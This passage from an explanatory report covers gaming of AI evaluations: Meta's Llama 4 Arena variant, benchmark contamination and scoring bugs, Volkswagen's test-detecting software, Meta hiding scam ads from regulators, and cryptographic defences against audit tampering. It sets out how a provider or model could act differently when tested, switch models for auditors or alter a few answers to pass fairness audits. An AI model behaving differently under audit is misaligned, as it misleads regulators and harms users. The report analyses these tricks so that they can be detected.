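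The site's operator, then called LMArena, said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced the statement. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers, and then tested the version that Meta had released. AiNews reported that this version did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder (2025) found that it ranked 32nd on 12 April, but cautioned that the differences between models are often marginal, so a drop of 30 places can look worse than it is.

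Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it often explores multiple variants, and described the experimental one as optimised for chat. An executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4's scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* recounts. LeCun was a very senior witness, but he wasn't neutral, because he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta.

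The launch post is a clear example of gaming. It contained the word "experimental", so the sentence about the rating was literally true, but a reader could easily assume that the rating belonged to the model on offer. LeCun's account is more serious because, if Meta put results from several models under one model's name without saying so, it made a false statement about each result that came from a different model.

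Rating a different model from the one released is a separate problem from picking the luckiest of 27 variants. Retesting the winner corrects for luck, but people really did prefer the experimental Maverick, so more votes would only have confirmed its high rating. Detecting a substitution requires testing the released product.

### What Arena has changed

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena first planned to mark a rating as provisional only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, any model that a provider first tested anonymously has a "preliminary" rating until it has collected enough new votes after its release. This is the same remedy as giving the best of the 27 variants 500 new questions.

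Other rules deal with the Maverick problem. A company that wants a rating on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must:

- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release;
- announce publicly that general access will follow within two weeks of the rating;
- keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one it tested, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test to avoid a bad result. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in the contests, while the official list of retired models contained 47.

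Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every private score and allow no withdrawals. The researchers also suggested limiting each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. Providers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they dislike, so a reader who sees a high rating can't tell how many variants the company tried. Readers also have to trust the company's promise that the tested and released models are identical, at least until users can compare the answers. A signed record of which model was tested would be stronger evidence.

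### Choosing favourable settings

A test score depends on both the model and the test conditions, such as the instructions before each question, the number of attempts and how the software marks the answers. A provider can test the same model under several combinations of these conditions and report only the best score, which is a form of selective reporting.

The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let the provider of a public model choose the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. A provider could have used this to ask for longer and friendlier answers. The current rules no longer mention the option. The old rule is evidence that providers had this opportunity, but not that any of them abused it.

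A company can legitimately use special settings to show the best that its model can do, and a customer with the same settings can get the same performance. The score is misleading when customers can't use those settings, or when the card compares it with a rival's score from an ordinary test. Readers usually can't check the score themselves. Of the 12 companies in the transparency index that published ability tests, only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them.

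### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test question and its answer during training may simply remember the answer. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same difficulty. Test questions can easily enter the training data by accident, since developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many tests are freely available. A provider could help readers by searching its training data for the test questions and publishing the overlap. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies did this adequately. Readers of these companies' model cards therefore can't tell how much of a score comes from memory, and an outsider who suspects that a model has seen the test will find it very hard to prove without the training data.

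Training on questions that are merely similar to those in a test can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions that resemble those on Arena. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while its performance on other tasks improved little.

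Arena answered that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment shows nothing about how human voters would react. The researchers point out that rankings on the two correlate at 98.6%. This is strong evidence that good models do well on both, but it doesn't prove that practising for one would raise a model's rating on the other by the same amount. The experiment shows that this kind of practice can raise a model's ArenaHard score substantially, but not how much it has affected the real leaderboard.

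Some companies have had much more Arena data to practise with. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. The researchers don't know which companies trained on it. Arena openly shares conversations with the providers of unreleased models to help them improve, so training on those conversations doesn't break the rules. But the model's rating will then partly reflect practice for Arena, and a buyer with a different use in mind would want to know that.

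### Publishing late and failing to update

A model card published weeks after the model comes too late for people who adopted the model at launch. California's law requires frontier developers to publish on time, but most providers have no such duty.

A more common problem may be that a card isn't updated when the model changes. Mamirov and colleagues write that major changes to a model rarely lead to an update of its documentation, though they offer this as background and didn't measure it. In the transparency index, all 13 companies published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number their versions. Customers of those six may find it hard to tell whether the model they use today is the one described in the card.

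Information can also disappear between one model and the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in the 2025 index it disclosed none of them. It was still one of the most open companies, with 66 points out of 100. Someone who read only the newer document would not know that the company had disclosed this information before.

### Safety conclusions that the tests do not support

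Providers often describe their safeguards in detail but say little about whether they work. Eight of the 13 companies in the index listed the kinds of safeguard they had built into the model, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how effective they were. If a card states that a provider has "addressed" a risk and supports this only with a list of measures, the reader can't tell whether the measures worked.

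A safety test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) swapped the demographic group in questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and checked whether the model changed its answer. Qwen-2.5-7B never did, but it had answered only 34% of the original questions correctly, and guessing among the three options would have scored about 33%. A model that doesn't understand the questions will also treat every group alike, so a provider could accurately report zero changed answers and still mislead readers by calling the model unbiased.

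### Wrong numbers that nobody intended

Li and colleagues found this example while checking their own work. They were using two small open-weight models to test whether five well-known safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They edited the benchmark questions, since rewording a question shouldn't change a model's score but changing its substance sometimes should. They kept finding faults in their own software and analysis, which they sorted into five types.

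| Type of failure | What happened | What a reader might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the model | The software changed the answer labels, but the scoring program kept using the old ones for every question in two benchmarks | The model is very stable |
| Answers the software can't read | A program understood only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The model does badly on truthfulness |
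| Marking against the wrong standard | The program counted the more stereotyped of two sentences as correct, so a model scored 0.99 | The model is almost perfectly fair |
| Faulty margins of error | The calculation treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated | The result has a different margin of error from the true one |
| A measure that doesn't fit the test | A model near guessing level never changed its answers when the group changed | The model is unbiased, or the benchmark is broken |

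The third row is the most alarming, because the same 0.99 meant that the model preferred the stereotype almost every time. The team made other marking errors. In one, the software always listed the correct answers first, and a model received a perfect score on a test of truthfulness. In another, the program checked only the model's 50 most likely next words for an answer. If neither permitted answer was among them, it defaulted to the more common one. The team introduced that fault while repairing an earlier one, and noticed it only by inspecting the raw output.

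These mistakes could make a model look better or worse than it is. A company under pressure to launch will probably investigate an unexpectedly bad score much harder than an unexpectedly good one, so mistakes that favor the model are more likely to be published, even if nobody lies.

The study can't show how common such faults are, because it covers only two models, 200 questions from each benchmark, one prompt template and one team's code. Some of the evidence on margins of error comes from older results outside the main study. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six of the team's checks, because two of the checks weren't yet in operation. The researchers describe the five types as a starting list and draw no conclusion about whether the benchmarks are valid.

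They propose that anyone who offers test results as evidence to a regulator should also publish a log of the errors found in producing them. Each entry would give the original wrong number, how someone discovered the fault, and how far the result moved after the repair. Honest teams would have to admit to some embarrassing mistakes, but the log wouldn't stop a dishonest team from leaving entries out, just as it could leave out unfavourable tests, unless someone else held a copy of the original records.

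## What did the diesel emissions scandal show about cheating on official tests?

The best-documented case of a carmaker cheating on an official test is Volkswagen's. The company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test was running, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. Volkswagen admitted to installing cheating software in 11 million diesels worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

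### How the software recognised a test

In the official laboratory test, a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds while the car stayed in place, its wheels turning on rollers, and instruments measured the exhaust. The main US pattern, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish it so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every carmaker faces the same one. A dishonest carmaker can also use the exact published pattern to program its software to recognize the test.

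In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software in the engine's control computer recognised a test. They used official updates from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, along with technical files that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. The software compared the distance a car had travelled with the time since it set off. Later versions held seven pairs of curves, each pair giving the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test. A car being tested on rollers stayed between the curves of one pair. Ten minutes into the FTP-75 test, at the test's average speed, it would have covered about 3.5 miles, while a car on a motorway at 65 mph would have covered nearly 11. Once a car had strayed outside all seven pairs, the software switched to its dirtier settings.

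The EPA's notice to Volkswagen, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also lists the position of the steering wheel among the signals. The wheel's position can reveal a test because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

Volkswagen's software treated each trip as a test until something ruled that out. If it mistook a slow drive through town for a test, the car ran clean for a while, which did the company little harm. If it mistook a test for ordinary driving, the car could have failed. The software therefore didn't have to be accurate, as long as it never missed a real test.

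Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the control computer, created this code and that Volkswagen enabled it by filling in the settings. The documents call it the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests it concerned engine noise. The researchers checked 926 versions of the software, spanning eight years, and found a potential defeat device in 406.

### What Volkswagen gained

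Every method of controlling nitrogen oxides in a diesel engine has a drawback. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces them but produces more soot, which clogs the soot filter. According to New York's lawsuit against Volkswagen, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would last 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000. Another method traps the nitrogen oxides, but the engine has to burn extra fuel at least every few minutes to clear the trap. Spraying urea into the exhaust works better, but the car needs a urea tank that someone must refill.

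The drawbacks of fully controlling a diesel's emissions hardly matter during a half-hour test on rollers, but over the life of a car they mean worse fuel economy, earlier repairs or an annoyed owner. Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel for the US market in about 2006. They soon realised that it couldn't meet both the stricter US limits and customers' expectations, and chose to cheat on the test.

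### The road tests in California

The researchers who exposed the problem weren't looking for cheating, and slides from CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's engine research centre, say "serendipity" played a major role. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know how European-style diesels performed on American roads, because European researchers had measured diesels emitting four to seven times the limit on certain routes. It hired a team at the university for about $69,387, according to the slides.

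Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The legal limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

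| Car | Method of control | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The report did not name the manufacturers, but the university later confirmed that the two worst results came from Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015).

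The team had ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which should emit less than cold ones. The researchers also compared their portable instruments with laboratory equipment. Car C's results were strong evidence that the limit could be met outside a laboratory, at least on ordinary routes. The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, although they stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

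Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that their three cars couldn't represent the whole industry. But a large sample wasn't needed to compare laboratory and road results. Cars A and B had passed the official test comfortably and then exceeded the limit many times over on the road, a difference that needed explaining.

### From an odd result to a confession

Volkswagen took 16 months to admit that its cars contained a defeat device. According to the EPA's notice of 18 September 2015, the company first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California tested updated cars in 2015 and found only a limited improvement. The regulators then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company could explain the results, and it admitted to the device in September 2015.

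The road tests let regulators ask Volkswagen a question it couldn't answer honestly without admitting that it had cheated, but the company told the truth only when threatened with losing a year's sales. Even then it did not disclose everything. In November the EPA accused it of using a device in some larger, 3-litre diesels, and Volkswagen told the agency only afterwards that every 3-litre diesel it had sold in the US since 2009 had one.

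In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The $4.3 billion total is roughly $7,300 for each US car involved. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists cheating, lying and obstructing justice among the company's offences. Fines and compensation have cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion, by Teknisk Ukeblad's count. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud and sent two of them to prison, the German broadcaster DW reported. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years.

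### Regulators had seen this before

From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer, dirtier fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The official test at the time was done with the air conditioning off. GM used the richer mixture to stop the engines stalling. It paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

A much larger case followed in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government. Their engines met the limits in the laboratory but switched on the motorway to a setting that saved fuel and produced more nitrogen oxides. The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines.

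US regulators learned from this, but mainly about trucks. Thompson and colleagues point out that by 2014 truck engines had to meet emissions limits in road use, while cars still had to pass only on laboratory rollers. Regulators had left cars out of the road checks even though the trick was old and the portable instruments existed.

### Lawful tuning and illegal cheating

A car can legally perform better in the laboratory than on the road. A carmaker can design an engine to do well at the speeds in the official test, and under the old European rules it could present a car with a fully charged battery, so that the engine used no fuel to recharge it. The ICCT's regular comparisons put the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide figures for new European cars at about 9% in 2001 and about 40% by the mid-2010s, and much of that gap came from gaming the test rather than falsifying results.

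The gap between laboratory and road emissions of nitrogen oxides extended well beyond Volkswagen. Light diesel vehicles, including cars, that had passed laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the limits in real driving, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts*. It's not possible to tell from that average how much of the excess came from illegal devices.

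The law has to draw a line somewhere in between, and some cases are harder to judge than Volkswagen's seven pairs of curves. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleared its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and a timer arguably doesn't detect one, but the researchers still concluded that the timer amounted to a defeat device.

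Many other diesels had a "temperature window", software that reduced exhaust gas recirculation when the air was too cold or too hot. Carmakers say this protects the engine. Volkswagen installed one in the update that replaced its original cheating software, and the German authority approved it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this replacement was also an illegal defeat device, because the emissions controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius (Agence Europe, *Dieselgate, Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen's software update illegal*). Much of Europe is colder than 15 degrees for a good part of the year. Volkswagen replied that its window began at 10 degrees and that the ruling supported its position (Insurance Journal, 2022).

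In August 2025 the court went further, ruling in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) that official approval of a car does not excuse the manufacturer from liability for an illegal device. One reason was that the authority that approved the car has not necessarily examined the device. The manufacturer is liable whether it installed the device at the factory or in a later update. National courts may cap compensation at 15% of the purchase price if this adequately covers the buyer's loss.

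An English judge has since read the rule much more narrowly. In *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a case with about 1.6 million claimants, the High Court considered 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The court held in July that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and must have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough, and both sides agreed that the laboratory limits didn't apply to road driving. The judge rejected most of the allegations but upheld a few, including one about a coolant temperature setting that Mercedes had removed in 2015.

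Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reported that the claimants' lawyers called this definition "a significantly narrower interpretation" than the one used elsewhere in Europe. The High Court said that under a broader definition it would have found defeat devices in cars from each of the lead manufacturers, although most of the allegations would still have failed. According to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), the judge refused permission to appeal in October, so the claimants must ask the Court of Appeal directly.

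EU law isn't settled either. A 2026 notice in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contains a question for the Court of Justice about whether to judge a car's emission controls as a whole or part by part. If they are judged as a whole, a carmaker could weaken one control on the road and argue that another made up for it.

### What changed afterwards

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. The EU had already begun work on a road test (ICCT, 2014). Thompson and colleagues note that the group drafting it was also considering random driving patterns in the laboratory. Either method makes it harder for a car's software to detect a test.

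The EU's road test, which uses portable instruments like the West Virginia team's, took effect in 2017. It initially let new diesel models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, though legislators later tightened this allowance. A new laboratory test, closer to real driving, began the same year. EU rules also require checks on cars already in use, so a carmaker can't rely on one good result before sale. Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Before that, it depended largely on national authorities, which might hesitate to punish an important local employer.

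These reforms appear to have helped. Roadside sensors have measured much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from the previous generation. The Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, around half the earlier gap. Some of that improvement came from a more realistic laboratory test, which raised the official figures without making any car cleaner. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them less often than assumed in the test. The Commission could measure these gaps because newer cars have meters that record their actual fuel use.

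### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI tests can be just as recognisable as FTP-75. An employer might send the CV tool 60 applications for one vacancy, while an examiner might send 1,000 old CVs in an afternoon, many of them identical except for the applicant's first name. A dishonest provider could copy Volkswagen's design by applying the correction in favour of women to every new account and dropping it only after a month of ordinary hiring, so an examiner would hardly ever see the tool without the correction.

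AI companies can also have similar motives for cheating. Employers might prefer a hiring tool's uncorrected rankings, and safeguards can make an AI system slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse a customer's request. The division of labour between Bosch and Volkswagen has a parallel in AI too. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model could blame the developer for a hidden switch, and the developer could reply that it only supplied the settings.

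The comparison is weakest on measurement. The law sets a numerical limit on a car's nitrogen oxide emissions, and anyone with the right instruments can check a car against it. The AI Act sets no such limit for a CV tool, so if an outsider measured 83%, the provider could answer that the outsider had used the wrong CVs, or jobs outside the tool's intended purpose. Volkswagen made excuses too, but regulators could put the same cars back on the rollers and disprove them. Even with cars, measuring the pollution is easier than proving its cause. The High Court found that none of the methods for isolating the effect of a particular engine setting was entirely satisfactory.

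Outsiders also have less access to an AI system than to a car. A carmaker doesn't know who is driving, but an AI provider that runs its tool on its own servers can see which account sent each request. A car also carries its software with it. Contag and colleagues could trace Volkswagen's device through eight years of versions because copies had spread to garages and hobbyists. If the provider of an online CV tool deleted its switch, its customers would have no copy of the old version to examine.

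Volkswagen couldn't repair its cars discreetly, because US regulators had to approve its modifications for one group of models after another. That process ran from January 2017 until at least July 2018, and the regulators rejected one proposal. An AI provider can change its product for every customer in minutes, often without anyone's approval. This helps when an honest provider finds a fault, but it also makes a test result weak evidence about the product a month later.

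The dispute over what counts as a defeat device could be even harder to settle for AI. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's switch, so investigators could look for the people who had ordered it. A trained model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. A rule that depends on purpose, like the High Court's, might not cover that model, but a rule based on how the product performs in ordinary use would.

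## Can a provider show auditors different behaviour from what users get?

In 2024 Meta noticed how Japanese regulators were checking its platforms for scam advertisements, and removed suspect advertisements from the searches they were using. Reuters reported this in December 2025 after reviewing internal company documents, in an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. The regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, which anyone can search by keyword, and Meta's staff realised that they were using it as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent advertisements in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent.

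Within a few months the staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Meta had feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Japan did not, and the ministry declined to tell Reuters why. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, which one document described as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

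Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said the company had deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library "means there are fewer scam ads on the platform". He also said that users' reports of scams had halved over the past year. Each deletion did remove a real scam. But if 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 300 of them, deleting those 300 brings the regulators' count to zero and leaves 97% of the scams running. The fall in users' reports is better evidence of progress, although the figure is Meta's own.

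In December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam advertisements broke EU law on online platforms, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the finding. The criticisms ABC News lists are about how Meta assesses and detects scams, not about the library searches.

### Why an announced audit is easy to manipulate

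The provider of an AI system can often change what an auditor finds without changing the product, whereas Meta had to delete real advertisements to change what regulators found. In a black-box audit, the provider sees every question the auditor sends, and its own servers produce every answer. It also usually knows when to expect the questions, because regulators currently have to notify a platform before they audit it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes this requirement. A provider that has been notified does not need software to recognise a test, as Volkswagen did.

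A provider could use a different model for the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a platform that shows the auditor a fair model, then switches to one that is more accurate but possibly unfair. A provider could also keep the same model and overwrite a few of its answers to the auditor, which is harder to notice because nearly everything the auditor sees is genuine.

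An auditor can make both tricks harder by sending questions one at a time through ordinary customer accounts. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analysed the worst case, in which the provider receives all the questions together and knows they come from an auditor. An announced audit with a fixed list of questions is close to that case.

In 2020, Facebook's recommendation algorithm changed without notice while outside researchers were studying it as part of a study of political polarisation, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). The change made their results a less reliable guide to the algorithm's normal behaviour, though it doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead them.

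### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much tampering it takes to pass a fairness audit. They measured fairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the share of one group that gets a favourable decision minus the other group's share. The CV tool shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women, so its gap is 5 percentage points, or 0.05. The auditor chooses a tolerance, ε, and passes the provider if the gap is no larger than ε in either direction.

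If the true gap on the audit questions is d, a provider that would otherwise fail has to change at least this many answers:

(|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up

Here |d| is the size of the gap regardless of its direction, and n_min is the number of questions about the smaller group. If an audit includes 200 women, changing one woman's result from "reject" to "shortlist" raises the women's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. The provider divides the excess gap by the effect of one change to find how many answers to change. Each change has the biggest effect in the smaller group.

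With 400 questions split evenly between two groups, the provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. But an audit of that size couldn't reliably detect such a gap even if the provider changed nothing, because at shortlisting rates like the CV tool's, chance alone would typically shift the measured gap by more than four percentage points.

The gap is larger for the CV tool, which would shortlist about 150 men and 125 women in a test on 500 of each. The provider could hide most of it by changing 20 women's results to "shortlist", only 2% of all the answers, which would bring the ratio of women to men shortlisted to 145/150, or 97%.

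An unbalanced set of questions makes cheating even easier. To hide five percentage points of a gap between two groups, a provider must change ten answers when each group has 200 questions, but only two when the smaller group has 40. An auditor should therefore include plenty of questions about the smaller group, even if it is a small part of the population.

### Questions with known answers

Auditors can catch altered answers by including canaries, which are questions whose true answers they already know from another source. Suppose the provider alters m of the n answers, and k of the questions are canaries. Let q be the probability that a canary looks like any other question to the provider, so that the provider doesn't know to leave it alone. Each canary then has a probability of q × m/n of exposing an alteration. The probability that at least one of them does is:

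1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With 400 questions and 20 perfectly disguised canaries (q = 1), the auditor would catch a provider that altered two answers about 9.5% of the time, and one that altered twenty about 64% of the time. If the provider could recognise half of the canaries, the 64% would fall to about 40%.

It helps to add canaries, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, but changes to only a few answers remain hard to catch. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two altered answers, the auditor would need 311 of the 400 questions to be canaries, leaving only 89 to audit.

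The auditor also needs a good source of answers to compare against the ones given during the audit. Godinot and colleagues suggest either querying the provider's public service beforehand or paying people to label the questions. Querying the public service is better for catching manipulation, because it shows the answers that ordinary users get. Human labels give the correct answers, but an honest system will get some questions wrong, so an auditor who treated every error as tampering would accuse honest providers. Answers from the public service can also go out of date if the provider retrains its model, and some models answer the same question differently on different days. The auditor should therefore ask the provider to explain a mismatch before calling it fraud.

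Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor whose only reference is a private set of correctly labelled examples. The auditor compares all the provider's answers with these labels and becomes suspicious if they contain more errors than a good honest model would make. The researchers proved that a provider that knows the examples and the auditor's threshold for suspicion can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor who uses a well-known public dataset as its reference therefore makes this deception easier, because the provider can obtain the same labelled examples.

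Keeping the examples private helps, but how much depends on the task. In the researchers' experiments on US employment data and photographs of celebrities, the simulated provider could disguise differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. When the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 questions, the unfairness that the provider could hide shrank to zero in one of the four settings, which involved recognising whether a celebrity was smiling. In the other three it could always hide some. Good models rarely misjudge a smile, so altered answers stand out. On harder tasks, which presumably include choosing job applicants, models make more genuine mistakes, and a dishonest provider can hide its altered answers among them.

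### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop the provider from knowing which answers matter:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of questions, such as 10,000 CVs.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the table's contents without revealing them, so it can't change an answer later without being caught.
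3. The auditor picks a random set of questions from the pool, adds some canaries and reads those answers by a method called private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request for each answer. The provider's server combines the request with the whole table and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can open, so the provider never learns which answer the auditor has read.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

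The auditor reads no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should reassure a provider that worries about its trade secrets. But the provider can no longer guarantee a pass by changing two carefully chosen answers. It has to make the whole pool look fair, and even then the auditor's random selection might not.

The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

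(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min, rounded up

In this formula, d is the gap across the whole pool, N_min is the size of the smaller group in the pool, and n_min is still its size in the audit set. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky selection. Godinot and colleagues write that their protocol "forces" a provider to change many more answers, but the theorem proves only that this number is sufficient, so a provider might succeed with fewer.

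A canary's chance of exposing an alteration depends on the share of answers the provider has altered, so the larger number of changes doesn't by itself make cheating easier to detect. If the pool is ten times the size of the audit set and the provider alters ten times as many answers, the share is the same. The auditor gains only because a cautious provider alters a larger share to protect itself against bad luck.

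The CV tool example shows how large the gain might be. Suppose the tolerance is 1.5 points, roughly equivalent to the promised 95% ratio. In an ordinary audit of 1,000 CVs, half of them from women, the provider must change 18 answers, and 20 perfectly disguised canaries would expose it about 30% of the time. With a hidden selection from a pool of 10,000, a cautious provider might change 250 answers to erase the whole five-point gap, and the same canaries would expose it about 40% of the time. A bolder provider could change only 175 answers and keep the detection risk at about 30%, but it would fail the audit nearly two-thirds of the time.

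A hidden audit set also has to be large enough that honest providers don't fail by chance. With 1,000 randomly chosen CVs, the measured gap for a perfectly even-handed tool would typically be off by nearly three points, so the tool would fail a 1.5-point tolerance more than half the time. An auditor who wants a tolerance that strict needs to read many more answers.

### How well hidden audit sets work

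Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on models trained on three datasets, covering credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter. They examined seven combinations of dataset and protected characteristic. In each, the tolerance was half of the model's true gap, and the pool was only twice the size of the audit set. They measured the models' gaps and used formulas to calculate how many answers a provider would change and how often canaries would reveal the changes, but they didn't carry out any attacks.

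The hidden audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases:

| Dataset and characteristic | Canaries | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 20 | 37% | 60% |
| Reoffending, race | 50 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 50 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 50 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

This doubling depends heavily on how the researchers set the tolerance. In all seven cases the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the theorem required a gap below zero. Since that is impossible, the researchers assumed that the provider would erase the gap completely. The result doubled because erasing a whole gap takes twice as large a share of altered answers as erasing half of it. With a larger tolerance or a less cautious provider, the improvement could be quite different.

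The hate-speech result was poor because the true gap was under one point, which left little to hide, and because the smaller group made up only about 8% of the pool. Auditors can correct the imbalance by selecting equal numbers from each group.

The encryption adds very little delay. Godinot and colleagues measured about a millisecond to retrieve one answer from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table. These times exclude the initial setup and running the model on the whole pool. A provider could cheaply run a simple classifier on 10,000 CVs, but would pay more to generate as many long answers with a large language model.

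The protocol also leaves some ways to cheat. The provider knows the whole pool, so it could label every question with a fairer model than the one its customers use. The commitment proves that the answers haven't changed since the provider stored them, but not that they came from the deployed model. Without a cryptographic proof or secure hardware to establish that, the auditor has to rely on the canaries. The provider also helps choose the pool, so it could press for one that leaves out the applicants its tool treats worst. A regulator that adopts the protocol should make the final decision on the pool and collect its canaries through ordinary accounts before announcing the audit.

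### What access to the model adds

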